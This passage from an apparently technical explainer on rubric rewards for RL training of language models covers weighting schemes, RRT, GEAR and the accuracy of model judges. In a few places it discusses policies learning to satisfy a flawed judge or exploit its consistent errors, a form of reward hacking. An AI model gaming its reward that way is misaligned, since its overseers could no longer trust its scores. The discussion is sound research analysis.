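With the class weights, the terse response scores 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 out of 5.3, and the full-dose response scores 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. With the numeric weights, the terse response scores 5 + 4 = 9 out of 21, and the full-dose response scores 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10.

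| Weights | Terse response | Full-dose response | Full-dose response, calculation criterion rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By class | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Numeric | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The two sets of weights rank the responses in opposite orders, although the verdicts are the same. If these two responses were the whole group, GRPO would give one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their rewards. The class weights would therefore train the policy towards the safe dose, and the numeric weights towards the overdose.

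The ranking flips almost entirely because of the pitfall, which accounts for 17% of the total under the class weights and about 5% under the numeric ones. If the class weight for pitfalls fell from 0.9 to below 0.7, the overdose response would score higher under the class weights too. If the generator had given the pitfall −2, the other value its instructions allowed, the two responses would tie at 9 out of 20.

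The last column depends on a single verdict. The calculation criterion asks for the steps to 780 mEq "before noting the adjusted dose for safety", which makes it two requirements in one. The full-dose response shows the steps but never adjusts the dose. A strict judge would reject it, and the terse response would then win under both sets of weights. A judge that noticed the arithmetic and overlooked the final clause would accept it. (Compound criteria like this one are a known source of judging errors.)

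### Letting the judge decide

For implicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues instruct the judge to consider all the criteria together, with their class labels, and return one whole number from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numeric weights.

A judge that reads the bicarbonate rubric this way might treat a wrong dose as a failure whatever else the response contains, and rate that response 2. Or it might just count the criteria that each response meets and rate both about 5. A developer can't tell from the rating which of these it did. Under explicit aggregation, a developer who finds a bad reward can look for the wrong verdict or the badly chosen weight, but implicit aggregation leaves only the rating to inspect.

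Implicit aggregation needs only one judgement per response, or 16 for a group of 16 responses. Marking each criterion separately takes about 120, at an average of 7.5 criteria per question. But implicit aggregation has only ten possible ratings, from 1 to 10, so every group of 16 contains ties, and GRPO treats tied responses as equally good.

The implicit version did best overall in the main experiment. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer.

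### Do the weights matter?

Another experiment in the same paper removed parts of the rubrics. It used rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and the same split of HealthBench as the comparison of generators.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, without class labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria, with class labels | 37.2% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
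| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The policy trained without labels scored highest. Its lead of 1.6 points is too small to show that labels do harm, since two nearly identical set-ups elsewhere in the paper differed by 1.3 points. But the experiment provides no evidence that labels help. The paper doesn't specify which kind of aggregation these runs used. Removing the labels would make all criteria count equally under explicit aggregation, but under implicit aggregation it would only remove the word "Essential" from what the judge sees.

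The experiment compares labels with no labels, not one set of weights with another, so it doesn't show that any weights will do. Weights affect training only when they change how the responses to a question compare. If good responses tend to meet most of the criteria and bad ones few, nearly any weights will produce the same ranking. The choice of weights matters more in cases like the overdose, where a response does well on many criteria but badly on the most important one. A few dozen such cases could easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,000 conversations.

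Pitfalls made no measurable difference, perhaps because, as Gunjal and colleagues suggest, the generator is poor at anticipating the policy's mistakes.

The policy trained on essential criteria alone scored lowest. HealthBench gives credit for completeness, so a policy that never learned to include the less important points would lose marks there. A short rubric also separates responses poorly. For example, three equally weighted criteria allow only four different rewards.

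### Criteria that every response meets

Some criteria have no effect on training whatever their weight. Write c for a response's mark on a criterion (1 if it meets it, 0 if not) and c̄ for the share of responses in the group that meet it. The distance between one response's reward and the group mean is then

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If every response meets criterion j, or none does, c equals c̄ and the term is zero. GRPO computes its advantages from these terms, so a criterion with a unanimous verdict can't favour any response over another. If all sixteen responses to the bicarbonate question recommended 780 mEq, the policy would learn nothing from the dose criterion, even though it is worth 5 points.

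All the responses in a group often get the same verdict on a criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) tested three small policies on four sets of questions and found that this happened for between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the combination. The share was highest on the science questions of Gunjal and colleagues, where an average rubric would have only one or two criteria left to distinguish the responses, though the developer still pays for the judge to mark every criterion.

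So a criterion's effect on training depends on both its written weight and how much the responses differ on it. Two methods from 2026 build on this, while still adding up the results for each criterion. DIVA replaces the written weights with the variance of each criterion's verdicts, which is highest when half the responses meet the criterion. POW3R keeps the written weights but increases them for criteria that some responses meet and others don't.

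### Rubric Response Theory

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), a method from Yazdani and colleagues, treats the verdicts as evidence about the response's hidden quality, z, and uses the best estimate of z as the reward instead of the sum of the verdicts. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who answered questions of unequal difficulty.

Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that response i meets criterion j is

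$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has an even chance of meeting it. Discrimination determines how steeply the chance rises with quality, so a criterion with low discrimination is nearly as likely to pass a bad response as a good one.

RRT assumes that most responses are close to average quality, with z following a standard normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts under that assumption:

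$$\hat{z}_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Big(c_{ij}\log P_j(z) + (1-c_{ij})\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2}\right]$$

For pitfalls, c is 1 when the response avoids the error. For example, a rubric might have two criteria, both with discrimination 1, one of difficulty 0 and the other of difficulty 1.5.

| Criteria met | Equal-weight sum | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.54 |
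| Only the easier one | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Only the harder one | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both | 1 | 1.21 |

Unlike the sum, RRT can separate the two middle patterns. In general, a verdict moves the estimate more when the model gave it a low probability. If a response had a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it pulls nine times as hard on the estimate as failing it would. At 90%, the ratio is reversed. An otherwise weak response therefore gains a lot from meeting a hard criterion, and an otherwise strong one loses a lot by missing an easy one. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same.

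Unanimous verdicts also regain some influence, because if every response meets a criterion, all the quality estimates rise, which changes how surprising the remaining verdicts are.

Yazdani and colleagues prove that, if the model is right and any two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights can capture all the available information about small differences in quality at every quality level. The best weights for telling two poor responses apart aren't the best for two good ones.

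A small neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the question and the criterion's text, so the method works on new rubrics. During training, RRT alternates between estimating the quality of each response with the network held fixed and adjusting the network slightly so that its predictions fit the verdicts better. The predicted difficulties are only a rough guide to the actual failure rates, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.48.

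In the main comparison, the policy was Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked the criteria. The questions came from four sets: the medical and science parts of RubricHub, the science set of Gunjal and colleagues, and RubricBench, a smaller collection with human-annotated rubrics. The scores below are averaged over the four sets and computed with the ordinary weighted sum, the formula that RRT replaces.

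| Reward in training | Share of rubric points earned |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 70.0% |
| Variance weights (DIVA) | 73.1% |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 73.8% |
| Adjusted written weights (POW3R) | 74.7% |
| RRT | 75.5% |

The evidence that RRT leads to better answers than the ordinary sum is weak. RRT beat the sum by 1.7 points, with one training run per method, and the gains were larger on criteria that the untrained policy usually failed. The gains disappeared with other policies. Measured by the share of criteria met, RRT was 0.2 points behind the sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. On HealthBench, which none of the policies had trained on, the Qwen3.5-4B policy met 60.9% of the criteria with RRT and 59.8% with the sum.

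Policies trained with RRT wrote shorter responses than those trained on the sum in all twelve combinations of policy and question set. With Qwen3.5-2B, typical length more than doubled under the ordinary sum and grew by about a fifth under RRT, and the two scores were nearly the same.

The model also helps to decide which criteria are worth marking. For a response of quality z, the expected information from a criterion is

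$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)}, \qquad u = a_j(z-b_j)$$

where φ is the normal density. The value peaks when the response has an even chance of meeting the criterion and falls towards zero when the verdict is nearly certain. RRT marks the most informative criterion for the group, updates its quality estimates and then chooses the next. With half the criteria marked, its policies earned 73.9% of the points, level with the ordinary sum on full rubrics. On the medical and science questions, this cut judging time by about half and the total time per training step by roughly a quarter. Marking a random half for the ordinary sum reduced its score to 71.4%. The savings are a stronger argument for RRT than the extra points are.

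For expert questions, RRT's main drawback is that it ignores the written weights, which reflect how much a doctor cares about each criterion. It instead weights each criterion by how well it indicates a response's general quality. Suppose responses with detailed working often recommend the full 780 mEq, while terse ones tend to give the safe dose. The dose criterion would then be a poor indicator of how a response does on the rest of the rubric. RRT requires discrimination to be positive, so the safe dose couldn't count against a response, but the criterion's discrimination would be pushed towards the permitted minimum of 0.05, and the most important criterion would count the least.

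Yazdani and colleagues restrict their claims to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality. To check this, they estimated that quality and found that it could explain 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the remaining dependence came from criteria with similar wording. They suggest that rubrics with real trade-offs may need more than one quality scale.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

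Some criteria make sense only if the response has met another criterion. Credit for using evidence well means little if the evidence is false, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEAR, a method that builds such dependencies into the reward.

Before training, a language model reads each question and its rubric and draws arrows from parent criteria to the child criteria that depend on them. It sees no responses, so the same arrows apply to every response to that question. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's credit that survives if the response fails the parent:

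- 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, where the child still has some value alone;
- 0.2 for a strong prerequisite;
- 0 for an activation, where the child doesn't apply at all without the parent.

The judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the response meets it. (For a pitfall, it is the probability that the response commits the error.) Working from parents to children, GEAR computes an adjusted score q and then adds up the weights as usual, dividing by the positive ones:

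$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j\,\in\,\text{parents of } i} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big), \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

A criterion without parents keeps its score. If the judge scores a strong prerequisite at 0.5, the child keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, of its credit. When every λ equals 1, the formula becomes the ordinary sum.

In the bicarbonate rubric, one arrow would be enough to restore the right order. The calculation criterion mentions an adjusted dose, so the safe-dose criterion is a plausible strong prerequisite for it. The full-dose response fails that prerequisite and keeps 0.6 of the 3 points for its calculation. Its total falls from 10 to 5 + 0.6 + 3 − 1 = 7.6 out of 22, or 0.35, which is below the terse response's 9 out of 22, or 0.41. If a model drew only the more obvious arrow, from the formula to the calculation, the full-dose response would still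 score higher because it meets both criteria.

### Results on medical, writing and legal rubrics

Lv and colleagues tested GEAR on HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal-practice tasks). They took 250 practical case analyses from PLawBench, each with a reference answer and a scoring rubric. The rubrics average four criteria and usually cover the facts, the statutory basis, the legal reasoning and the conclusion.

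Under the instructions for drawing legal arrows, a correct summary of the facts is often a prerequisite for the reasoning, and the reasoning often supports the conclusion. The instructions also allow a conclusion to be partly right without complete reasoning, and they forbid arrows from the conclusion back to the facts.

In the case of the tenant who withheld rent because the heating was broken, a response might get the facts wrong while the judge accepts its reasoning and conclusion. With equal weights on these three criteria, the ordinary sum gives it 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If the facts are a strong prerequisite for the reasoning, the reasoning keeps 0.2 of its credit. If the reasoning is also a weak prerequisite for the conclusion, the conclusion keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The reward then falls to 0.88 out of 3, or 0.29, because the factual error lowers the credit for both the reasoning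 and the conclusion.

The methods in the main comparison shared the same rubrics, judge and training set-up, and differed only in how they combined the marks. Each score is the average of three training runs. The hard-gating column is for a method that uses the same arrows as GEAR but removes all of a child's credit when the response fails the parent.

| Test | Policy | Ordinary sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
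|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 held-out conversations | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| HealthBench, 500 held-out conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| WritingBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| WritingBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| PLawBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| PLawBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

GEAR gained between 5.5 and 8.4 points over the ordinary sum. Hard gating did worse than the sum everywhere, probably because one wrong verdict on a parent removes credit that the response deserved. Random arrows, in the same number and of the same types, did slightly worse than no arrows, so GEAR's gain doesn't come merely from giving less credit.

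The legal results are the least certain because they come from only 50 test questions. The published spread of 0.6 to 0.9 points on PLawBench measures variation between training runs, not between questions. A different 50 questions could shift the averages by several points, although all the methods would face the same ones. A separate evaluation, using PLawBench's own grading prompt and Google's Gemini as the judge, found a similar gap, with GEAR at 74.4 and the sum at 68.1, averaged over both policies. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the original judge, but the separate evaluation used the same questions.

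In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people also preferred GEAR's response in 72.9% of the cases that weren't ties. Lv and colleagues caution that the comparison measured how well responses seemed to fit the rubric, not whether a domain expert would find them correct.

Other parts of the training set-up can matter as much as the arrows. The same paper reports results for the explicit method of Gunjal and colleagues, which is also a weighted sum. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method scored 49.5 on HealthBench, 7.2 points below the paper's own ordinary sum. Adding GEAR raised the score to 55.0, still below the ordinary sum in the paper's simpler set-up.

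In 300 cases that people labelled by hand, GEAR nearly eliminated credit for criteria whose prerequisite had failed, but it kept only 65% of the credit that responses had properly earned. Two annotators judged 91.7% of a sample of 180 arrows valid. They didn't count the arrows that the model had missed, which is the kind of error that would leave the overdose answer ranked first.

Lv and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, in which they rewrote each child criterion to include its prerequisite and then used the ordinary sum. The average score over the three tests and both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Stating the prerequisite in the criterion therefore produced more than half of GEAR's gain. For the bicarbonate question, the calculation criterion could award its 3 points only to a response that also recommends a partial dose.

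## How accurately do model judges mark a checklist?

In the bicarbonate example, the verdict on one criterion decided whether the overdose or the safe dose earned the higher reward. Researchers check judges in three ways. Some compare a judge's verdicts on single criteria with an expert's. Others give the judge two answers, one known to be better, and check whether it scores that one higher. The most direct test is to train a policy with the judge and measure how well the policy performs.

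A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it wrongly accepts the same criterion for every response, it often disagrees with the expert, but the error cancels out in GRPO, and the only loss is that the criterion no longer affects training. A judge that marks every criterion correctly except the dose agrees with the expert on six out of seven, but may still train the policy to recommend an overdose.

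### Why raw agreement misleads

The percentage of verdicts on which judge and expert agree overstates the accuracy of lenient judges when responses meet most of the criteria. If an expert marks 80 criteria as met and 20 as not met, a judge that marks every criterion as met without checking the responses will agree with the expert 80% of the time.

Most studies therefore report macro-F1, which scores the two verdicts separately and averages them. For "met", the F1 score is

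$$F_1^{\text{met}} = \frac{2 \times \text{criteria that both mark as met}}{\text{criteria the judge marks as met} + \text{criteria the expert marks as met}}$$

The score for "not met" has the same form. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for chance. If p is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out their verdicts at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

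The table compares the judge that accepts everything with one that makes ten mistakes in each direction.

| Judge | Raw agreement | F1, met | F1, not met | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ten mistakes each way | 80% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Only the second judge is useful for training, because the first gives every response the same reward. But neither measure uses the weights, so a mistake on a 5-point item about a dose counts the same as a mistake on a 2-point item about a remark.

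### Experts and models on the same criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 law and finance questions for *PRBench* from 182 professionals, who also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. To choose a judge, they had two experts and several models mark responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of these questions. The figures for models are averages over the two experts.

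| Marker | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The models scored slightly higher on kappa and the experts slightly higher on macro-F1, so their ranking means little. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

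Matching a second expert is a modest standard here. If equal numbers of criteria were met and unmet, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that the experts disagreed on about one verdict in five. Independent experts in a separate check accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, so the disagreement was mostly about whether a particular response met them.

OpenAI had made the same kind of comparison for HealthBench, comparing its model grader's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. Akyürek and colleagues report higher macro-F1 for PRBench than for HealthBench, both between model and expert and between experts. HealthBench is the main test in this field for models trained for medicine, and its individual verdicts are at least as uncertain as the physicians' disagreement implies.

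In *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues at Nvidia found much stronger agreement among human raters. Their 80 tasks require long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Specialists wrote the criteria and marked responses from three models, and two other specialists re-marked 1,127 of the response-criterion pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. The best of more than 40 judge configurations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.792, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.763.

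When two raters mark the same share of criteria as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, and the scores of the three models in PRBench fit this formula closely. By that conversion, the specialists in ProfBench would have a macro-F1 of about 0.96, and the best judge a kappa of about 0.58. So the leading judges performed about equally well on the two benchmarks. They matched the experts in PRBench but fell well short of them in ProfBench, because the experts were nearly unanimous in ProfBench and inconsistent in PRBench. ProfBench's reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, which may have left fewer ambiguous ones.

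Among Meta's Llama models, increasing the judge's size helped much less beyond 8 billion parameters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with 1 billion parameters to 0.732 with 8 billion, but only to 0.770 with 405 billion. Scores varied more between subjects than between good judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.873 in physics but 0.702 in chemistry, where no other judge did better.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges were biased towards particular models. GPT-4.1 scored all three models too high, by 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points, which would do little harm under GRPO. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored OpenAI's o3 14.5 points too low but Grok 4 only 0.7 points too low. In training, all the responses come from one policy, but a judge that similarly marked some writing style too low would push the policy away from that style.

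Verdicts of this quality are good enough to compare models on a benchmark. ProfBench's chosen judge gave each of the three models a total score within 1.3 points of the one from human verdicts, since mistakes largely cancel over so many verdicts. A training reward depends on far fewer verdicts, so it is noisier. If a judge gets 80% of verdicts right and its mistakes are independent, the reward from seven equally weighted criteria has a standard deviation of 0.4/√7, or 0.15, which is about the weight of one criterion. Over 1,000 verdicts, the standard deviation is 0.01. Random mistakes also average out over many training updates, but consistent ones don't, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

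### Spotting a worsened copy

Gunjal and colleagues used their 3,027 pairs of clinician-approved replies and worsened copies to test whether a rubric helps a judge recognise the better answer. o3 might worsen a copy by introducing an outdated fact, dropping a warning, replacing specific advice with generalities, or making the tone colder.

Judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, either with the rubric or by direct scoring. The rubric raised accuracy for judges of every size, and most for the smallest ones. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer also helped, but less. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart.

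Recognising a worsened copy is easier than comparing the responses a policy produces in training. The copy shares most of its text with the original, and every deliberate change is for the worse. For the bicarbonate question, a copy might omit only the warning about overcorrection. The policy's own responses differ in several ways at once. For example, one might give the safe dose with no working, while another shows full working but gives an overdose. The judge then has to decide which difference matters more, which the test does not measure. The instructions to o3 also ruled out dangerous advice, so the errors would not have included overdoses.

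The rubric probably had an unfair advantage too. Its writer seems to have worked from the clinician-approved reply, so the criteria would have listed facts from the answer that was supposed to win. Deleting one of those facts from the copy would then almost automatically make the copy fail a criterion. The rubrics written without a reference answer are the fairer comparison, and their smaller gain is the better estimate of what a checklist adds.

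Ties may also explain part of the gain. A pair counted as a success only if the original scored strictly higher, and with ten possible ratings, a judge without a rubric could easily give both answers an 8. A checklist that led the judge to notice the missing warning would break the tie. Breaking ties is useful under GRPO, but it is a different benefit from correcting a judge that preferred the wrong answer.

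### Policies trained with different judges

The same researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with each of four judges on medical questions, once with rubrics and once with direct scoring.

| Judge | Rubric | Direct scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

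The table doesn't support Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that rubrics consistently yield stronger policies across all judge sizes. For the two middle judges, the gaps are only 0.1 and 0.8 points, both smaller than the 1.3-point difference between the paper's two near-identical set-ups. Each figure comes from one training run, without error bars.

There is better evidence that rubrics help on average. The mean advantage is about 2 points. If equivalent runs typically differ by 1.3 points, the mean of four such differences would vary by about 0.65, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. But much of the advantage comes from the smallest judge.

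The paper's claim that rubrics make results more consistent across judges also depends on the 7-billion-parameter judge. Across all four judges, scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 with direct scoring. Without that judge, the rubric scores still span 2.9 points, but the direct scores span only 0.5. With rubrics, the smallest Qwen judge also trained a better policy than the two larger ones.

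Gunjal and colleagues suggest that rubrics help small judges by breaking the evaluation into binary criteria. But these runs used implicit aggregation, where the judge never gives a verdict on any criterion. The results therefore show that small judges benefit from seeing a checklist, but leave open whether they can mark one accurately.

### Getting a verdict out of a small model

Marking every criterion of every response with a large model is slow and expensive. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether much smaller models could do it and compared three ways of getting a verdict from them.

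The usual way is to have the model write "yes" or "no". The second method looks at the probabilities the model assigns to those two words before it writes either. The score for a criterion is then

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

which is a graded mark, so it distinguishes a near miss from a clear failure. The third method, a probe, ignores the model's choice of words. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Xie and colleagues took this list at the last token of the prompt, left the model itself unchanged, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict from the numbers whether the response met the criterion.

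The methods were tested on 300 questions from the science set of Gunjal and colleagues, each with the reference answer and a small Qwen model's answer as the two responses to mark. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth. The table gives macro-F1 for judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Judge size | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
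| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

With the probe, even the smallest model marked criteria more accurately than the largest model did in its written verdicts. The 1.7-billion model's written verdicts were mostly too lenient: it accepted a criterion that GPT-4o rejected in 33.7% of all cases, and rejected one that GPT-4o accepted in 4.2%. In one example, the question was about the main process that releases energy in stars, and the response named the fusion of hydrogen into helium. The model's written verdict accepted a criterion that also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy, while the probe rejected it.

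The comparison favours the probe, because Xie and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts and then tested it against more of GPT-4o's verdicts. When they trained the 1.7-billion model itself on such verdicts, the score for its written answers rose from 0.443 to 0.708. So at this size training could account for about two thirds of the probe's advantage. It might account for more, since the model was trained to mark whole rubrics but tested on one criterion at a time.

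The choice of responses may also have made the probe's task easier. Half were reference answers, some as short as the single sentence on boric acid, which fails most of its own rubric, so a probe could do well partly by learning that short responses fail. When the researchers added responses from two other model families, the 1.7-billion probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, though it still scored far higher than the other two methods.

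Agreement with GPT-4o also doesn't guarantee agreement with experts. Members of the research team agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of 600 verdicts, after weighting. That figure is raw agreement, and the check used general questions rather than the science set.

Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy with each of several judges. GPT-4o graded the resulting policies on 100 held-out science questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232 on the same questions.

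| Judge used in training | Macro-F1 with GPT-4o | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6-billion probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7-billion probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4-billion probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8-billion probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8-billion written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The policy trained with the most accurate judge performed worst, and the one trained with the least accurate judge came second. The exact order is unreliable because most of the intervals overlap and each judge was used in only one training run. But the gap between the policies trained with the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter probes is large enough to take seriously, and the less accurate of those two probes produced the better policy.

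The researchers think this happened because the 8-billion-parameter probe had stopped telling responses apart. In eight groups of four responses, taken from the point in training where they compared the policies, the probe's rewards were nearly identical within each group. That leaves GRPO little to learn from except noise. But the policy had already trained against this probe for 800 steps, so the uniformly high rewards could equally mean that the policy had learned to satisfy the probe without satisfying GPT-4o. Eight groups aren't enough to determine whether the probe stopped telling responses apart before or after the policy learned to satisfy it.

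The probe's savings are clearer than its gain in quality. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time in the training run, compared with 25 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. The total times differed less, at about 9 and 11 hours, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time in both runs. GPT-4o's verdicts for fitting the probe cost about $2.43. It is uncertain whether the probe also trains a better policy than the larger judge, since the two intervals overlap and GPT-4o, whose verdicts the probe had learned to copy, was also the final examiner. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, the research team preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 and the untrained one in 6, but they didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

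A small judge can also learn from people's verdicts. In *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric marking, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on college chemistry answers that teaching assistants had graded on 27 yes-or-no criteria. The model agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In earlier work, the dataset's creators had trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the assistants' verdicts, and it reached 86.8% agreement. A developer with a stable set of criteria and enough expert marks may do better to train a small judge than to pay for a large one.

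### What happens when the judge changes

The toolkit's larger test used 65 questions about AI research, with 931 criteria written by experienced researchers. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked reports from three commercial research systems. The table shows the weighted share of criteria each system met.

| System | Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
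|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Sonnet and ranked the systems in the same order, but it gave higher scores. The increase was uneven, at 15 points for OpenAI's system and 4 for Grok. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Sonnet as the judge but not with Gemini. In training, uneven increases in score would change the gaps between responses and could reverse the order of two that are close.

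The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria, for a kappa of only 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria on listing items or depth of coverage. If experts mainly contribute analysis, the judge is least reliable on the criteria that reflect their contribution.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested common remedies for unreliable judges, such as shuffling the order of options, supplying graded examples and taking a vote among several runs. They used 80 synthetic chatbot conversations and six criteria, most of them graded scales. Gemini 3 Flash chose the exact reference label in 60.4% of cases, GPT-5.4-nano in 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 19.4%. None of the remedies, tried separately, changed any judge's accuracy by more than 5.4 points, and a vote among the three models did worse than Gemini alone. The same Llama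 model scored a macro-F1 of 0.732 on ProfBench's yes-or-no criteria. Graded scales may therefore be a poor choice for a small judge, although the prompts and subjects also differed.

Claims about training also depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a Qwen3-4B policy on about 320 instruction-following questions, using experts' criteria and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12. On 81 other questions, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but they had used those same questions to pick the best of ten saved versions, which inflates the gain. They then generated new responses from the original and trained policies and had GPT-5.4-mini mark them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). Both the responses and the judge were new, so this check can't show how much of the original gain depended on Gemini.

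## Is a checklist better than comparing a response with the expert's answer?

In theory, a rubric should have little advantage over reference scoring, where the judge reads the expert's whole answer. A perfect judge could work out every criterion that the generator took from that answer, so a rubric could help only through anything the generator added.

Because real judges make mistakes, a rubric could help in two other ways. Splitting the answer into parts may stop the judge from overlooking one of them, and deciding in advance which parts matter may make the marks more consistent across responses. If the gain comes from the generator's knowledge, a developer could get it more simply by having the generator write a fuller reference answer. If it comes from fewer oversights or more consistent marks, it should shrink as judges improve.

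### The headline gain and the smaller one

The best-known result for rubric rewards, a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, comes from a comparison with direct scoring, where the judge has no access to the expert's answer in any form. It therefore doesn't show whether a checklist is better than comparing a response with that answer. The comparison with reference scoring does test this. Gunjal and colleagues describe the gains over reference scoring as "small but consistent" and claim them only for implicit aggregation. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that rubrics match or outperform reference scoring.

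Gains also look large when they are expressed as percentages of low scores. In the paper's comparison of judges, rubrics gained 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge, which is a relative gain of 10%. In another experiment in the same paper, described below, the relative gain over direct scoring was 50%. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the training questions and the test set.

On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the checklist's gain over direct scoring was at most 7%, and its gain over reference scoring was even smaller. A model of this size gets about a third of the questions right, so a 7% relative gain is two or three percentage points, or about five of the test's 198 questions. Repeating the test with shuffled options reduces the noise from option order but not the noise from the small number of questions.

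The generic rubric did worse than the per-question rubrics, so splitting the judgement into parts isn't enough if the parts aren't specific to the question.

### Reference, rubric, both or neither

The paper's most informative experiment used separate HealthBench conversations for training and testing. Four of its training runs form a two-by-two comparison.

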